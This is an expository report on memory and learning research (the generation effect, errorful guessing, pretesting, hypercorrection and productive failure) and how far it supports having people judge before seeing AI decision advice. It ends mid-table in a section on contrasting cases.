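# Productive failure and the generation effect as models for judging before seeing AI advice

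## What is being compared?

The generation effect is the finding from memory research that people remember material they produced themselves better than material they read. Productive failure is a lesson design in which students try a problem they cannot yet solve, and a teacher then explains the solution in relation to their attempts. Both place an attempt before the answer. Some designers of AI decision aids use the same order. For example, a doctor records a judgment, then sees the AI's recommendation, and may then revise the judgment. Despite the similarity, the learning research may not give any reason to expect better decisions from this order.

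### Three cases

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) compared University of Toronto students who produced words with others who read them. Students in the first group saw a word and the first letter of another, and used a rule to work out the second word. For example, in a batch of cards with the rule "synonym", a student who saw "rapid" and "f" would say "rapid, fast" aloud. The other group read the same pairs aloud with both words printed in full. After a hundred cards, each student got a sheet with sets of three words and circled the one in each set that had appeared earlier. Slamecka and Graf constrained the answers this tightly so that both groups would handle the same words, and the students who had to produce them seldom made mistakes (the median error rate was 6%). Other experimenters use simpler fragments, such as "friend" with the i and the e missing (an example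 from Karpicke and Zaromb, 2010).

A ninth-grade class in Singapore received a table of the goals that three footballers scored in each of twenty years. Working in groups, the students had forty minutes to invent a formula for consistency that would help an imaginary club hire the most consistent player. They had not been taught standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. The table was designed so that all three players had the same average and the same range, so the obvious measures did not separate them. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, report that the groups came up with about six solutions each and that none of them found standard deviation. The teacher then compared the students' formulas with one another and worked through the standard one. Other students, with the same teacher, had the explanation first and worked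 on the footballer problem afterwards. "Failure" here means only that students typically cannot reach the target solution by themselves, though they may get part of the way.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, using 40 X-ray images. One group first worked through a list of 33 possible findings for each image, marking each finding as present or absent and estimating how likely it was. They then clicked a button to reveal the estimates the AI had already made, with a red triangle beside each finding it rated at 60% or more, and could change their answers. The other group saw the AI's estimates from the start.

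### Produce, then receive

The class and the radiologist both commit to an answer and then receive another one. In the Toronto experiment, the student says "fast" but nobody supplies the word afterwards, because the cue makes the answer nearly certain. Later experimenters added that second step in a procedure called errorful generation, where people guessed at answers they mostly could not know and were then shown the right ones.

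| | Word cards | Footballers | Dog X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person's own answer right? | Nearly always | Not fully, by design | It varies from case to case |
| What comes next? | Nothing | A teacher's explanation | An AI estimate for each finding |
| Is that right? | Does not apply | Yes | Not always |
| What do researchers measure? | Memory for the words, straight afterwards | Understanding of the concept, the next day | The final diagnosis of the same image |

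The student's faulty formula does no harm, because no one acts on it and the teacher replaces it within the lesson. The radiologist's answer is the product of the work, and the AI advice that follows may be worse than the radiologist's first answer. The radiologist may then give up a correct finding because the AI disagrees, a risk that has no close equivalent in a class with a competent teacher. The standard of correctness is also less certain in the X-ray study, where Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it.

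This report usually calls the radiologist's procedure judge-first, meaning that a person records a judgment before seeing AI advice and may then revise it. In an advice-first procedure, the person sees the advice before or while forming a judgment. The US Food and Drug Administration makes a similar distinction in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images. A "second reader" device displays its marks only after the clinician has done a conventional reading, while a "concurrent" device makes them available at any time. One common argument for judge-first concerns anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees or states pulls their later judgment toward it. By this definition, people can also anchor on their own first answer.

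### Performance and learning

The distinction learning researchers draw between performance and learning helps to clarify the bottom row of the table. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "performance" for what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it. "Learning" is the relatively permanent change that lets a person remember and apply something later, in other settings and without the original help. The two can move in opposite directions, so one can't be reliably inferred from the other.

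Samani and Pan (2021), in *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics*, give a clear example from a university course with 350 students in two lecture sections. Within each four-week stage every student did the same 84 homework problems, and only the order differed. One section had the conventional arrangement, typically three problems in a row on each topic. The other section had the topics mixed, so that each problem called for a different approach from the one before. Halfway through, the sections swapped. On the homework itself, mixing hurt. Students got 69% right against 74% in the first stage, and 67% against 76% in the second. Then came surprise tests, with new and harder problems on topics that the students had last met more than a week earlier. Here the students with mixed homework averaged 54% against 43%, and in the second stage 47%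 against 27%. An instructor with only the homework marks to go on would have picked the wrong method. (The analysis leaves out students who did not hand in every assignment, a little under a fifth of the course.)

Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, explain such splits with two properties of a memory: retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind at the moment, and storage strength, which is how firmly it connects with the rest of what the person knows. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength. A student who does three capacitor problems in a row still has the formula in mind for the third, so that problem goes smoothly but adds little storage strength. If the student no longer has the formula in mind and must recall it, the work is slower and more error-prone, but on this theory it adds more storage strength.

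Researchers compare gaps of this kind across studies using an effect size, written *d* or *g* (*g* includes a correction that matters mainly in small samples). It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, the measure of spread that the Singapore class was trying to work out. The effect sizes on the surprise tests in the physics course were *d* = 0.40 and *d* = 0.91. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.40 puts the average student with mixed homework ahead of about 66% of the other group, and 0.91 puts that student ahead of about 82%.

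### Desirable difficulties

In 1994 the psychologist Robert Bjork gave the name "desirable difficulties" to conditions that make practice harder, and often make it look less successful, but improve what learners retain. Examples include mixing topics, spreading study over time, taking a test on a chapter instead of rereading it, and producing an answer instead of reading it. The last of these connects the student with the word cards to the class with the footballers. In both cases, someone withholds an answer for a while on the theory that the effort of working without it has a lasting benefit.

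Bjork and Bjork emphasize the word "desirable" in "desirable difficulties," writing that "many difficulties are undesirable during instruction and forever after." A difficulty helps when it triggers mental work that supports learning, but not when the learner lacks the background knowledge to respond to it. In *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, Bjork (2016) applies this condition to generation, where learners must be able to produce the answer from their prior knowledge and the available cues. The Toronto students easily meet this condition, but the Singapore students do not, at least if success means arriving at standard deviation, so an advocate of productive failure has to explain what else the attempt does for them.

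Harder practice does not always improve learning. In *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule on the acquisition of ECG interpretation skills* (2017), students learned to read electrical recordings of the heart. On a delayed test, those who had practised with the types of recording mixed together got 24% right, while those who had practised one type at a time got 34%, the reverse of the physics result. Only 51 students took that test, and all were complete novices. The result fits Bjork's condition but is hardly enough to establish it.

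### The accuracy of one decision

Fogliato and colleagues scored the radiologists on the image in front of them, with the AI's estimates on the screen. They measured decision accuracy, which is whether a particular decision is right. This is closer to performance than to learning because people make the decision on the spot, with help. The AI could improve a radiologist's decisions on every image without making them any better at reading X-rays by the end of the year. It is also possible that a radiologist might learn a great deal from a procedure that leads to some wrong calls.

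Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model this kind of trade-off mathematically. An algorithm chooses which information a person considers, and the person uses it to make a prediction but understands what matters less accurately than the algorithm does. The algorithm can select information the person already knows how to use, which gives better predictions now. Or it can select more informative items whose importance the person has yet to learn, which gives worse predictions until the person learns it. The more weight the algorithm's objective gives to future decisions, the more it favours the informative items.

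This makes the classroom analogy awkward. A desirable difficulty tends to lower performance in the moment and improve it later. Applied literally, the analogy predicts that judge-first will make today's decisions slightly worse but improve unaided judgment later. A hospital might well want that for its trainees, but it doesn't help the patient whose image is on the screen. If judge-first is to improve today's decision, it has to do so in some other way, and the obvious candidate is protection against bad advice.

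*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "overreliance" to mean accepting wrong AI advice and "underreliance" to mean rejecting correct advice. It takes the goal to be "appropriate reliance", the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Scepticism alone does not achieve this, because someone who ignores the AI altogether never over-relies on it but also loses the benefit of its correct advice. If the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, a procedure that makes people more doubtful of all its advice could lead them to reject any of the 80 correct recommendations, while it can help them catch at most 20 wrong ones.

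Some researchers define overreliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines it as switching away from a correct first decision after receiving wrong advice. Underreliance, defined just as strictly, is keeping a wrong first decision despite correct advice. These definitions exclude people who would have made the AI's mistake unaided, which seems fair, but applying them requires a record of the first judgment. If a radiologist sees the AI's advice first and reports a fracture that is not there, and the AI had flagged the same fracture, we can't tell whether the AI caused the error.

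Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure, in which participants made the decision in steps, and 4 used a concurrent one (some count as both). Judging first is therefore a common measurement method in this field as well as a design that people want to test. An experiment in which every participant judges first can show how people treat advice once they have their own answer. But to measure the effect of judging first, researchers need a comparison group that sees the advice straight away.

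### Does the benefit carry over?

Writers on AI in education already draw the comparison with productive failure. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) includes an "access-timing gate" among its AI techniques for teachers. The gate unlocks the AI only after the student has made an independent attempt, which the paper justifies as mirroring productive failure. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) draws on the same research to argue that the timing of students' access to generative AI may determine whether it supports or undermines their learning. Both works concern students, for whom later learning is the goal, so the idea needs little adaptation.

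In decision support, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from a long-standing result in the learning sciences, that people need to engage with information to learn from it. The paper's hypothesis is that the same engagement will also help people notice and disregard incorrect AI suggestions, reducing overreliance while improving learning.

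That may be so, but the Singapore class received a correct explanation after forty minutes, and a wrong formula did no harm in the meantime. The radiologist can't be sure of getting a correct answer afterward, or that a wrong first judgment will do no harm. The question is whether trying first still helps when the advice that follows may be wrong.

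## Why do people remember answers they produce better than answers they read?

Nearly every answer on the word cards was right, so they are the simplest case for explaining why producing an answer helps. The best-supported explanation is that a person who produces a word pays more attention to it and links it more firmly to its cue. Effort alone does not seem to be the reason, although it is the most obvious explanation.

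### Five experiments

Slamecka and Graf ran five experiments, each with 12 or 24 students. The first used a hundred cards, twenty for each of five rules relating two words: synonyms, opposites (long, short), rhymes (save, cave), members of a category (ruby, diamond) and words that go together (lamp, light). The students who produced the second word later recognized more of those words than the students who read them, and they felt surer of their choices. This held whether they had four seconds for each card or went at their own pace. The size of the advantage did not differ reliably between rules.

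In the second experiment, every student produced half the words and read the other half, and only some of the students knew that a test was coming. The advantage for produced words was just as clear, and knowing about the test made no difference to the scores. For each word they recognized, the students also marked whether they had produced it or read it, and they were right 74% of the time.

Slamecka and Graf tested whether producing a word makes people more alert to everything on the card, in which case they should remember the cue word better too. In the third experiment, which used rhyming pairs, they found a benefit only for the word the student had produced. The fifth experiment made this less certain. Over five rounds of study and testing, students saw one word of each pair and wrote down the other. They recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read. For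 cue words the figures were 53% and 51%, but the difference between the two gaps was small enough to be chance. In the fourth experiment, students wrote down all the words they could remember without cues. They again recalled more of the words they had produced, though the advantage narrowed in the last two of the five rounds.

### How large is the effect?

*The generation effect: A meta-analytic review* (Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, 2007) pooled 445 effect sizes from 86 studies and found an average of 0.40, the same as the smaller of the two gaps in the physics course. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) covered 310 experiments from 126 articles. It used 1,653 average scores for single groups or conditions, which together make up 804 comparisons between producing and reading. People remembered about 58%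 of what they had produced and 48% of what they had read. Larger experiments found smaller gains, which can mean that some disappointing results were never published. When McCurdy and colleagues projected the trend to an experiment of unlimited size, the gain was still 8 percentage points.

The design of the experiment makes a bigger difference. The gain was 14 points when the same people produced some words and read others, but 7 when one group produced and another read. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) had already warned that the first design inflates the effect, partly because people may pay less attention to the words they only have to read. The 7-point gain between separate groups is evidence against some researchers' argument that this shift of attention explains the whole effect. Someone who switches from reading answers to producing all of them has no read answers to neglect, so 7 points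 is probably the better estimate of what they gain.

The gain also depends on the test and on the delay before it. In a recognition test, people pick out the words they met earlier. In cued recall they see the cue and supply the word, and in free recall they get a blank sheet. These are the averages that McCurdy and colleagues found:

| | Read | Produced |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of test** | | |
| Recognition | 62% | 77% |
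| Cued recall | 53% | 66% |
| Free recall | 27% | 36% |
| **Delay before the test** | | |
| None | 48% | 58% |
| 5 minutes to a day | 49% | 58% |
| More than a day | 44% | 61% |

The memory advantage of produced answers over read ones was larger after a day, which is encouraging for anyone who wants lasting memory. Bertsch and colleagues had found the same pattern. But only about 40 of the comparisons involved a delay that long, and they mostly come from different experiments than the comparisons with short delays.

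How well people remember an answer they produce also depends on how tightly the task constrains it. A loose task gives only a cue, such as "open", and accepts any answer. A tighter one adds a rule ("give the opposite"), and the tightest, like Slamecka and Graf's, also gives part of the word ("cl"). People later remembered about 64% of the words from loose tasks, 59% from the middle group and 53% from the tightest. The difference appeared when people had to recall the words, but not reliably when they only had to recognize them. These scores cover only the words people produced, without subtracting their scores for words they read, and the two people who sorted the tasks agreed only moderately, so the order is more trustworthy than the exact gaps. If the order is right, Slamecka and Graf's procedure produces one of the weaker versions of the effect.

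### What explains it?

According to the effort theory, producing a word takes more work than reading it, and the extra work strengthens the memory. If so, harder tasks should bring a bigger benefit. In experiments that included both easy and hard versions of a task, McCurdy and colleagues found a gain over reading of about 18 points for the easy versions and 17 for the hard ones. They had to rely on each experimenter's judgment of what was hard, so this result may not rule out the theory. But it is evidence against a simple reading of "desirable difficulties" in which more struggle always means more learning.

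An explanation based on meaning has better support. In 1982 McElroy and Slamecka asked people to complete rhymes for words like "sand". Producing the answer helped people remember real words such as "band", but not made-up ones such as "dand". In pooled results, McCurdy and colleagues report a gain of 13 points for words, 21 for numbers and practically nothing for made-up words. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) found the effect for "cheesecake" but not for "cheese ketchup", even though both words in "cheese ketchup" are familiar. They concluded that the answer has to form a coherent unit, and that being a word the person already knows is neither necessary nor sufficient.

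The most prominent theory is that producing a word strengthens two processes, attention to what sets the word apart from others, which psychologists call distinctiveness, and attention to relations, such as the link between the cue and the word. A student can read "rapid, fast" aloud without noticing that the words are synonyms, but a student who has to get from "rapid" to a word beginning with "f" has to think about how they are related. Hirshman and Bjork argued for two processes because the size of the benefit varied between cued and free recall in a pattern that no single process could explain.

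This theory relies on a more general principle, called "transfer-appropriate processing", that practice helps most when it uses the same mental operations as the later test. Recognizing a word among similar ones depends on its distinctive features, and cued recall depends on its link with the cue. Free recall depends more on links between the words in the list, and a task that presents one card at a time does little to build those links. The smaller gain for free recall fits this theory well.

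The two-process theory is the best available, but it has not had a very demanding test. McCurdy and colleagues count the gains on all three kinds of memory test as support for it, although the effort theory would also predict those gains. They also acknowledge that researchers mostly infer the processes from the test scores that the processes are supposed to explain.

### Memory for the surroundings

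Producing a word also affects what people remember about the occasion. McCurdy and colleagues found that people were about 8 points better at remembering details such as where they had met a word, or whether they had produced it or read it, but about 5 points worse at remembering how it looked on the page, such as its colour or typeface. The average gain across all these details was only 3 points.

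The principle of matching practice to test explains why producing a word weakens memory for its colour and typeface but not for its place. Someone searching for the opposite of "open" is thinking about meaning, while someone reading "closed" is looking at print. A rival theory, that producing a word uses up attention and leaves less for its surroundings in general, wrongly predicts that memory for place should suffer too. McCurdy and colleagues tested seven theories and found support for four: the two-process theory, the theory about meaning, the matching account of surrounding details, and a simpler theory that producing a word strengthens its links with its surroundings generally. They consider the last too broad, because it doesn't fit the loss for colour and typeface.

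### From words to texts

The benefit also appears with texts, which people need to remember more often than lists of word pairs. Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, pooled 20 studies with 3,551 participants. Some participants had to produce part of a text, for example by filling in missing letters or putting scrambled sentences in order, while others read the same text intact. The average benefit of producing text was *g* = 0.41. It did not differ significantly between comparisons with a time limit (0.45) and those without one (0.37), which suggests that the main cause isn't the extra time that filling in letters takes compared with reading.

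The benefit depended on whether the task made people do something that the text had not already prompted them to do. Readers of factual texts tend to focus on separate facts. With these texts, the benefit was 0.77 for reordering sentences, which makes people work out how the facts connect, but only 0.23 for filling in letters. Stories already lead readers to connect events, and with stories the benefit was larger for filling in letters (0.57) than for reordering sentences (0.36), although that difference could be due to chance.

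The overall average of 0.41 may be too high. Studies up to 2000 averaged 0.63, and later ones averaged 0.28. Small studies also tended to report larger effects. One correction for this lowers the overall average to 0.28, though another check found no sign of selective publication. The benefit was close to zero for texts of more than 900 words, but only 12 of the 129 results came from texts that long. Almost all the tests covered only what the text had stated. Six results came from tests of understanding beyond that, and their average of 0.21 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

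### When studying the answer works better

A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution. Beginners who study worked examples usually do better on a later test than beginners who work on equivalent problems unaided. This "worked-example effect" seems to contradict the generation effect, because the people who are given the answers do better than those who have to produce them.

Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, in *The worked example effect, the generation effect, and element interactivity* (2015), proposed that the complexity of the material determines whether the generation effect or the worked example effect appears. They measure complexity by "element interactivity", the number of things a person has to hold in mind at once. A student can learn the foreign word for "apple" without thinking about the word for "cat", so vocabulary is low in element interactivity, even though a whole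 language takes a long time to learn. A nine-year-old multiplying out (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) must keep track of the symbols, the four products and how they combine, which the researchers count as about 16 elements. On their account, a beginner who searches for the solution alone has little mental capacity left for learning it, and a worked example removes the need to search.

The number of elements depends on the person as well as the problem. Someone who knows that the answer is *a*² − *b*² can retrieve it as a single element. By the same logic, an X-ray that gives a student a dozen things to keep in mind at once may be one familiar pattern to a specialist.

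The same researchers tested both halves of the proposal in *When Instructional Guidance is Needed* (2016), with 47 children aged about twelve at a school in Chengdu, China. The children studied eleven geometry formulas for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, one group wrote out each formula from its name while the other studied the list again. On a blank-sheet test, the children who had written out the formulas got 81% right, against 71% for the others. Four hours later, all the children worked on finding the areas of combined shapes, such as a rhombus joined to a trapezium. One group studied two worked examples and solved two similar problems, while the other solved all four problems unaided. This time the group with more guidance scored higher, 91% against 86%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

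The reversal is in the direction Chen and colleagues predicted, but the experiment is weak evidence that element interactivity caused it. As they point out, memorizing formulas differs from solving area problems in many other ways. The children had also read the formulas just before writing them out, so they were recalling answers, whereas Slamecka and Graf's students produced answers they had not seen. *Relations between the worked example and generation effects* (2016), a follow-up with immediate and delayed tests, again concludes that the generation effect relies on simple material and the worked-example effect on complex material. This fits the wider literature, where experimenters have mostly demonstrated the generation effect with word pairs and the worked-example effect with subjects like algebra and physics.

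### Right answers only

Slamecka and Graf's students made few mistakes, and in the first experiment the researchers left wrong answers out of the scoring, so the advantage they measured is for correct answers. It is also only an advantage in memory, since the students already knew that "fast" means "rapid". A radiologist who produces a diagnosis may well remember it better than one who reads it off a screen, but that doesn't make the diagnosis more likely to be right.

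Slamecka and Graf suggested an experiment that would come closer to the radiologist's situation, though their aim was to test whether producing a word helps only because it is an act of recall. If so, people who try and fail to produce the word should get no benefit. The experiment would give these people the correct word after they failed, then test whether they remembered it better than people who had only read it.

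## Does a wrong guess help or harm later learning?

In 1983 Slamecka and Fevreiski asked people to complete word pairs that were either manageable ("pursue, av__d") or hard ("pursue, a_____"), then showed them the answers. As Clark (2016) recounts in *When and Why does Learning Profit from the Introduction of Errors?*, people later recalled the words they had failed to produce about as often as the words they had produced, and recalled both more often than words they had only read.

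Most experiments since 1965 suggest that a wrong guess usually improves memory for the right answer, provided that the guess is related to the answer and the person then sees the answer. A wrong guess, unlike a failure to find a word, does leave something in memory that may compete with the right answer, as when a radiologist records a wrong diagnosis. Advocates of "errorless learning" advised teachers to prevent mistakes for this reason, and Butler and Peterson (1965) found that a wrong answer on one test can become "stamped in" and reappear on the next.

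### Guesses that are nearly always wrong

The standard procedure for studying errorful generation comes from *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning* (Kornell, Hays and Bjork, 2009). A participant sees the word "whale" and has eight seconds to guess which word goes with it. Most people type something like "dolphin". The pair "whale, mammal" then appears for five seconds. For other pairs, the participant reads both words without guessing. On the final test, the participant sees "whale" and has to supply "mammal".

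The researchers chose word pairs so weakly linked that people would guess the second word correctly only about 5% of the time, and they left those correct guesses out of the analysis. If anything, this exclusion biases the results against guessing, because the pairs people guess correctly are probably the easiest to remember.

Kornell and colleagues compared guessing with reading a pair for five seconds, which matched the guessers' time with the answer, and for 13 seconds, which matched their total time on the task. Guessing led to better recall in both comparisons, even though the guessers in the second saw the answer for less than half as long as the readers. *The Pluses of Getting It Wrong*, a Scientific American article co-written by the memory researcher Henry Roediger, reports that guessing improved recall by about 10%, both straight after study and an average of 38 hours later. The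 benefit also appeared when one group guessed and another read, the stricter design that halved the ordinary generation effect.

In two other experiments, the questions had no true answers. For example, participants tried to name the peace treaty that ended the fictional Calumet War, then learned it was the Harris Treaty. They remembered more of these invented answers than people who read them for the same five seconds without guessing first. But they did no better than people who had more than twice as long to read, so for this material, guessing was about as good a use of the time as extra reading.

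Answering "dolphin" to "whale" is an error only because the experimenter chose "mammal" as the correct response, as Clark points out. To find out whether guessing helps with real questions, researchers needed material with real answers.

### Questions before reading

Richland, Kornell and Kao (2009), in *The Pretesting Effect*, used a two-page essay by the neurologist Oliver Sacks about a man who lost his colour vision. One group spent two minutes on five questions, such as what to call total colour blindness caused by brain damage, and then read the essay for eight minutes, a sequence researchers call pretesting. The other group read for all ten minutes. On the final test, the first group did better on the questions they had tried, again by around 10%, and this held for questions they had initially got wrong.

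A question also tells the reader what to look for, which could explain the whole result. Richland and colleagues therefore marked the important passages with italics or bold type for both groups, and the advantage remained. In another experiment, a third group memorized the questions without being asked to answer them, supposedly so that they could test other students later. These people did better than the group with extra reading time but worse than the people who had tried to answer. Knowing the question helps, then, and attempting it adds something more. (Some of the memorizers may have attempted the answers in their heads, in which case the experiment understates the value of trying.)

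The benefit seems to extend beyond students. Yan, Rea and Sana (2025), in *The pretesting effect is robust throughout adulthood*, tested 273 people aged 18 to 82 and found that the benefit did not depend on age.

### What happens to everything else?

St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Guessing as a learning intervention*, pooled experiments in which people tried some questions and then had to find the answers in a text or video. For the questions people had tried, the average benefit was *g* = 0.54 (97 results), which puts the average person who tried them ahead of about 71% of those who did not. For the rest of the material, which makes up most of a lesson, the average benefit was 0.04 (91 results), or practically nothing.

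Although the average effect on the other material is nearly zero, a few experiments have found gains and a few have found losses. Sana and Carpenter (2023), in *Broader benefits of the pretesting effect*, traced some of this variation to where the answers appear in the lesson. When the answers came late, people also remembered more of the material before them, but when the answers came early, guessing helped only with the questions themselves. This would make sense if people pay close attention until they find the answers and less attention afterwards.

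The benefit of guessing spreads more easily within a single fact. Pan and Siauw (2026), in *Pretesting effects for facts reflect lexical over semantic or structural features*, asked people to guess one part of a sentence such as "Kingston is the capital of Jamaica". With ordinary trivia, guessing the subject ("Kingston") improved memory for the other term ("Jamaica") but did not reliably improve memory for the subject. The subjects of trivia facts tend to be rare words, which are harder to learn. When the researchers wrote new facts in which the two terms were about equally common, guessing either one improved memory for both.

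Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, found that asking people questions before they read a factual text did not help them draw inferences from it. This evidence suggests that someone who records a judgment and then learns the answer is likely to remember that answer better, but unlikely to learn much about related questions.

### Why the guess has to be related

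Huelser and Metcalfe (2012), in *Making related errors facilitates learning, but learners do not know it*, had people learn pairs of related and unrelated words. Participants either studied a pair for five or ten seconds, or spent the first five seconds guessing wrong before they saw the right answer. Guessing wrong helped them learn the related pairs but not the unrelated ones, and, as the title implies, they did not notice that it had helped.

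One explanation is that a person trying to guess the word paired with "whale" thinks of related ideas, such as dolphins, oceans and great size. The person can then connect the answer "mammal" to ideas already in mind, but not an unrelated answer like "spoon". On this account, the benefit comes from searching for the answer, and it matters little which wrong word the person guesses.

Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012) tested this by restricting the search. They found the wrong guesses that people most often made, such as "wave" for "tide", where the answer was "beach". Some participants then read "tide, wave" before they saw the correct pair. Others had to complete "tide, wa__", which left them almost no freedom. The final test gave these results:

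| Before seeing "tide, beach" | Correct on the final test |
|---|---|
| Guessed freely | 68% |
| No guess, more time with the correct pair | 57% |
| Read "tide, wave" | 47% |
| Completed "tide, wa__" | 39% |

The people in the bottom row produced a wrong answer that many of them would have thought of anyway, yet they did far worse than the free guessers. Reading someone else's wrong answer did not help either, and those readers were more likely than the guessers to repeat the wrong word on the final test. It seems that a wrong answer on its own tends to hinder learning, but that searching freely through related ideas helps more than the wrong answer hurts.

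Clark's experiments are consistent with this. Guessing a word with a related meaning helped people learn related pairs, but guessing a rhyme did not. The ordinary generation effect, by contrast, also occurs when people produce rhymes.

Another explanation is that the guess links the cue to the answer. At the final test, "whale" reminds people of "dolphin", which then reminds them of "mammal". Clark looked for this and did not find it. Metcalfe and Huelser (2020) also reject this explanation in *Learning from errors is attributable to episodic recollection rather than semantic mediation*. They argue that people remember the episode in which they said "dolphin" and then learned the answer was "mammal". If so, remembering the mistake is useful because people remember the correction with it.

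### Errors that people are sure of

Nobody is much attached to a guess like "dolphin", but a professional may be confident in a judgment. There is good theoretical reason to expect confident errors to be the hardest to correct, because the strongest response to a cue usually interferes most with its rivals, and people tend to be confident in their strongest responses.

In Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001), participants answered questions, rated their confidence and saw the right answers. When they took the test again, they were most likely to have corrected the errors they had been most confident about, a pattern researchers call hypercorrection. Butterfield and Metcalfe had expected the reverse. At the retest, some people came up with both their old answer and the right one, and they nearly always knew which was right.

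One account of hypercorrection is based on surprise. Janet Metcalfe gave Scientific American the example of people who wrongly answer that amethyst turns blue when heated. Someone who wasn't sure of that answer probably won't remember being told that it turns yellow, but someone who was certain would be surprised and pay more attention to the correction.

The other account is based on prior knowledge. People are usually confident about subjects they know well, where they have more to connect the right answer to and may have half known it already. A keen geologist who gets the amethyst question wrong is more likely to remember "yellow" than someone who has never thought about minerals, whether or not either of them is surprised.

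The two accounts are compatible, and they are hard to separate because the same people tend to be both knowledgeable and surprised. In *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect*, Fazio (2010) found that delaying the feedback did not reduce hypercorrection and that trick questions did not cause it. The delay result is a mild problem for any version of the surprise account that requires the person to have just committed to the answer, but a firmly held belief may last until the feedback contradicts it.

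Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, tested people on science questions. After a week, they still found hypercorrection, meaning that people were more likely to correct confident errors than hesitant ones. Some confident errors returned, however, because a person who forgets the right answer can still fall back on the old belief.

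All of these experiments compare one kind of error with another, so they do not show that making a confident error is better than reading the answer in the first place. *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) also describes confident errors as easy to correct only if people receive the right answer.

### When the right answer comes late

Hays, Kornell and Bjork (2012), in *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study*, varied the time between the guess and the answer. Seventy students learned pairs such as "frog, pond", either by guessing and then seeing the pair or by seeing the pair twice. Guessing was better than seeing the pair twice when the two steps came one after the other, but worse when about nine and a half minutes separated them.

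That comparison slightly disadvantages guessing, since reading something twice with a gap in between is a good way to remember it. A second experiment used pairs that students read only once, for five seconds. This time, guessing and seeing the answer late was neither better nor worse than not guessing.

The reason appears to be that the wrong guess competed with the correct answer. On the final test, students gave their own earlier wrong answer more than four times as often as they gave the cue's most common associate. In a third experiment, Hays and colleagues got around this competition by reversing the test, so that students saw "pond" and had to supply "frog". "Toad" is much less likely to come to mind in this direction, and students did remember more of the pairs they had guessed at, even when the answer had come late. The guess had strengthened the link between the two words, but this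 didn't show on the usual test.

The benefit of guessing may be unusually sensitive to delayed feedback when people are learning word pairs. Kornell (2014) found that guessing at trivia questions helped even when the answers came 24 hours later, perhaps because a meaningful question leaves more in memory for the answer to connect to. Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia (2025), in *The Pretesting Effect*, delayed feedback by 24 hours in one experiment and 48 in another. Guessing still worked better than reading, although immediate feedback worked better than delayed feedback.

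### When it is missing or wrong

Students sometimes don't need explicit feedback if the lesson gives the answer. Soderstrom and Bjork (2023) began several lectures in a psychology course with short multiple-choice quizzes, without giving the answers. On the final exam, students did 8 to 9% better on material that the quizzes covered. Carpenter and colleagues (2018) had less success with a single question before a lecture. The benefit was about 7% at the end of the lecture, and a week later it was too small to distinguish from chance.

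A wrong guess can't help people learn the right answer if they never see it, and they may become more confident in the guess. Fiechter and Kornell (2021) reported that answering a factual question makes people more confident in the same answer later. Their explanation did not rely on the answer coming to mind more easily the second time. Li and colleagues (2026), including Fiechter and Kornell, now attribute the added confidence partly to that ease and partly to giving the same answer again, neither of which is evidence that the answer is right.

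False feedback may be worse than none, because guessing can help people remember the answer they see next even if it is false. Guessing helped people remember the treaty said to have ended the Calumet War, although the war was fictional. Guessing before seeing AI advice could also help someone remember wrong advice.

Guessing first may do less to strengthen memory for a false answer when that answer looks wrong. McGillivray and Castel (2010) showed people faces and asked them to guess each person's age before seeing the answer. Over 90% of the guesses were wrong, but guessing improved memory for ages that suited the faces. When the researchers assigned ages that did not suit the faces, guessing helped less. If this carries over to other material, a first guess will most improve memory for plausible false answers, which are also the hardest to catch.

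Feedback can explain a mistake as well as correct it. A mistake in algebra usually has a reason that a teacher can discuss, whereas a wrong guess at a word pair leaves nothing to explain. Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) found that students learned more when teachers discussed students' errors and the reasons for them than when teachers concentrated on reaching the correct solution.

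## How does trying a problem before the lesson help people learn?

On average, students who try a problem before the lesson understand the concept better than students who have the lesson first, but they are no better at calculating. Researchers agree less about why, though the teaching that follows the attempt seems to matter at least as much as the attempt. A student's faulty formula for measuring consistency, for example, usually captures something true about the numbers and misses something else, and productive failure depends on a teacher pointing out both.

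### Preparing people for a lecture

Schwartz and Bransford (1998) pointed out in *A Time for Telling* that lectures work well for some audiences. Football coaches can learn a great deal from a talk by the most successful coach of the decade because they have already faced the problems it addresses. Students often haven't faced the problems a lecture addresses, so they memorize it without seeing what it is for.

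Schwartz and Bransford tried to supply the missing experience with "contrasting cases", examples chosen so that comparing them brings out differences a beginner would overlook. One set came from research on memory and included what six people had written about a visit to the doctor. Five mentioned checking in with the receptionist, but only one mentioned following the nurse. Students had to find patterns like this for themselves and graph them.

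In the third of their experiments, 36 college students learned about memory in one of three ways. A week later they all predicted the results of a new memory experiment, and Schwartz and Bransford counted how many of the relevant ideas each student used:

| Preparation | What came next | Ideas used |
|---|---|---|
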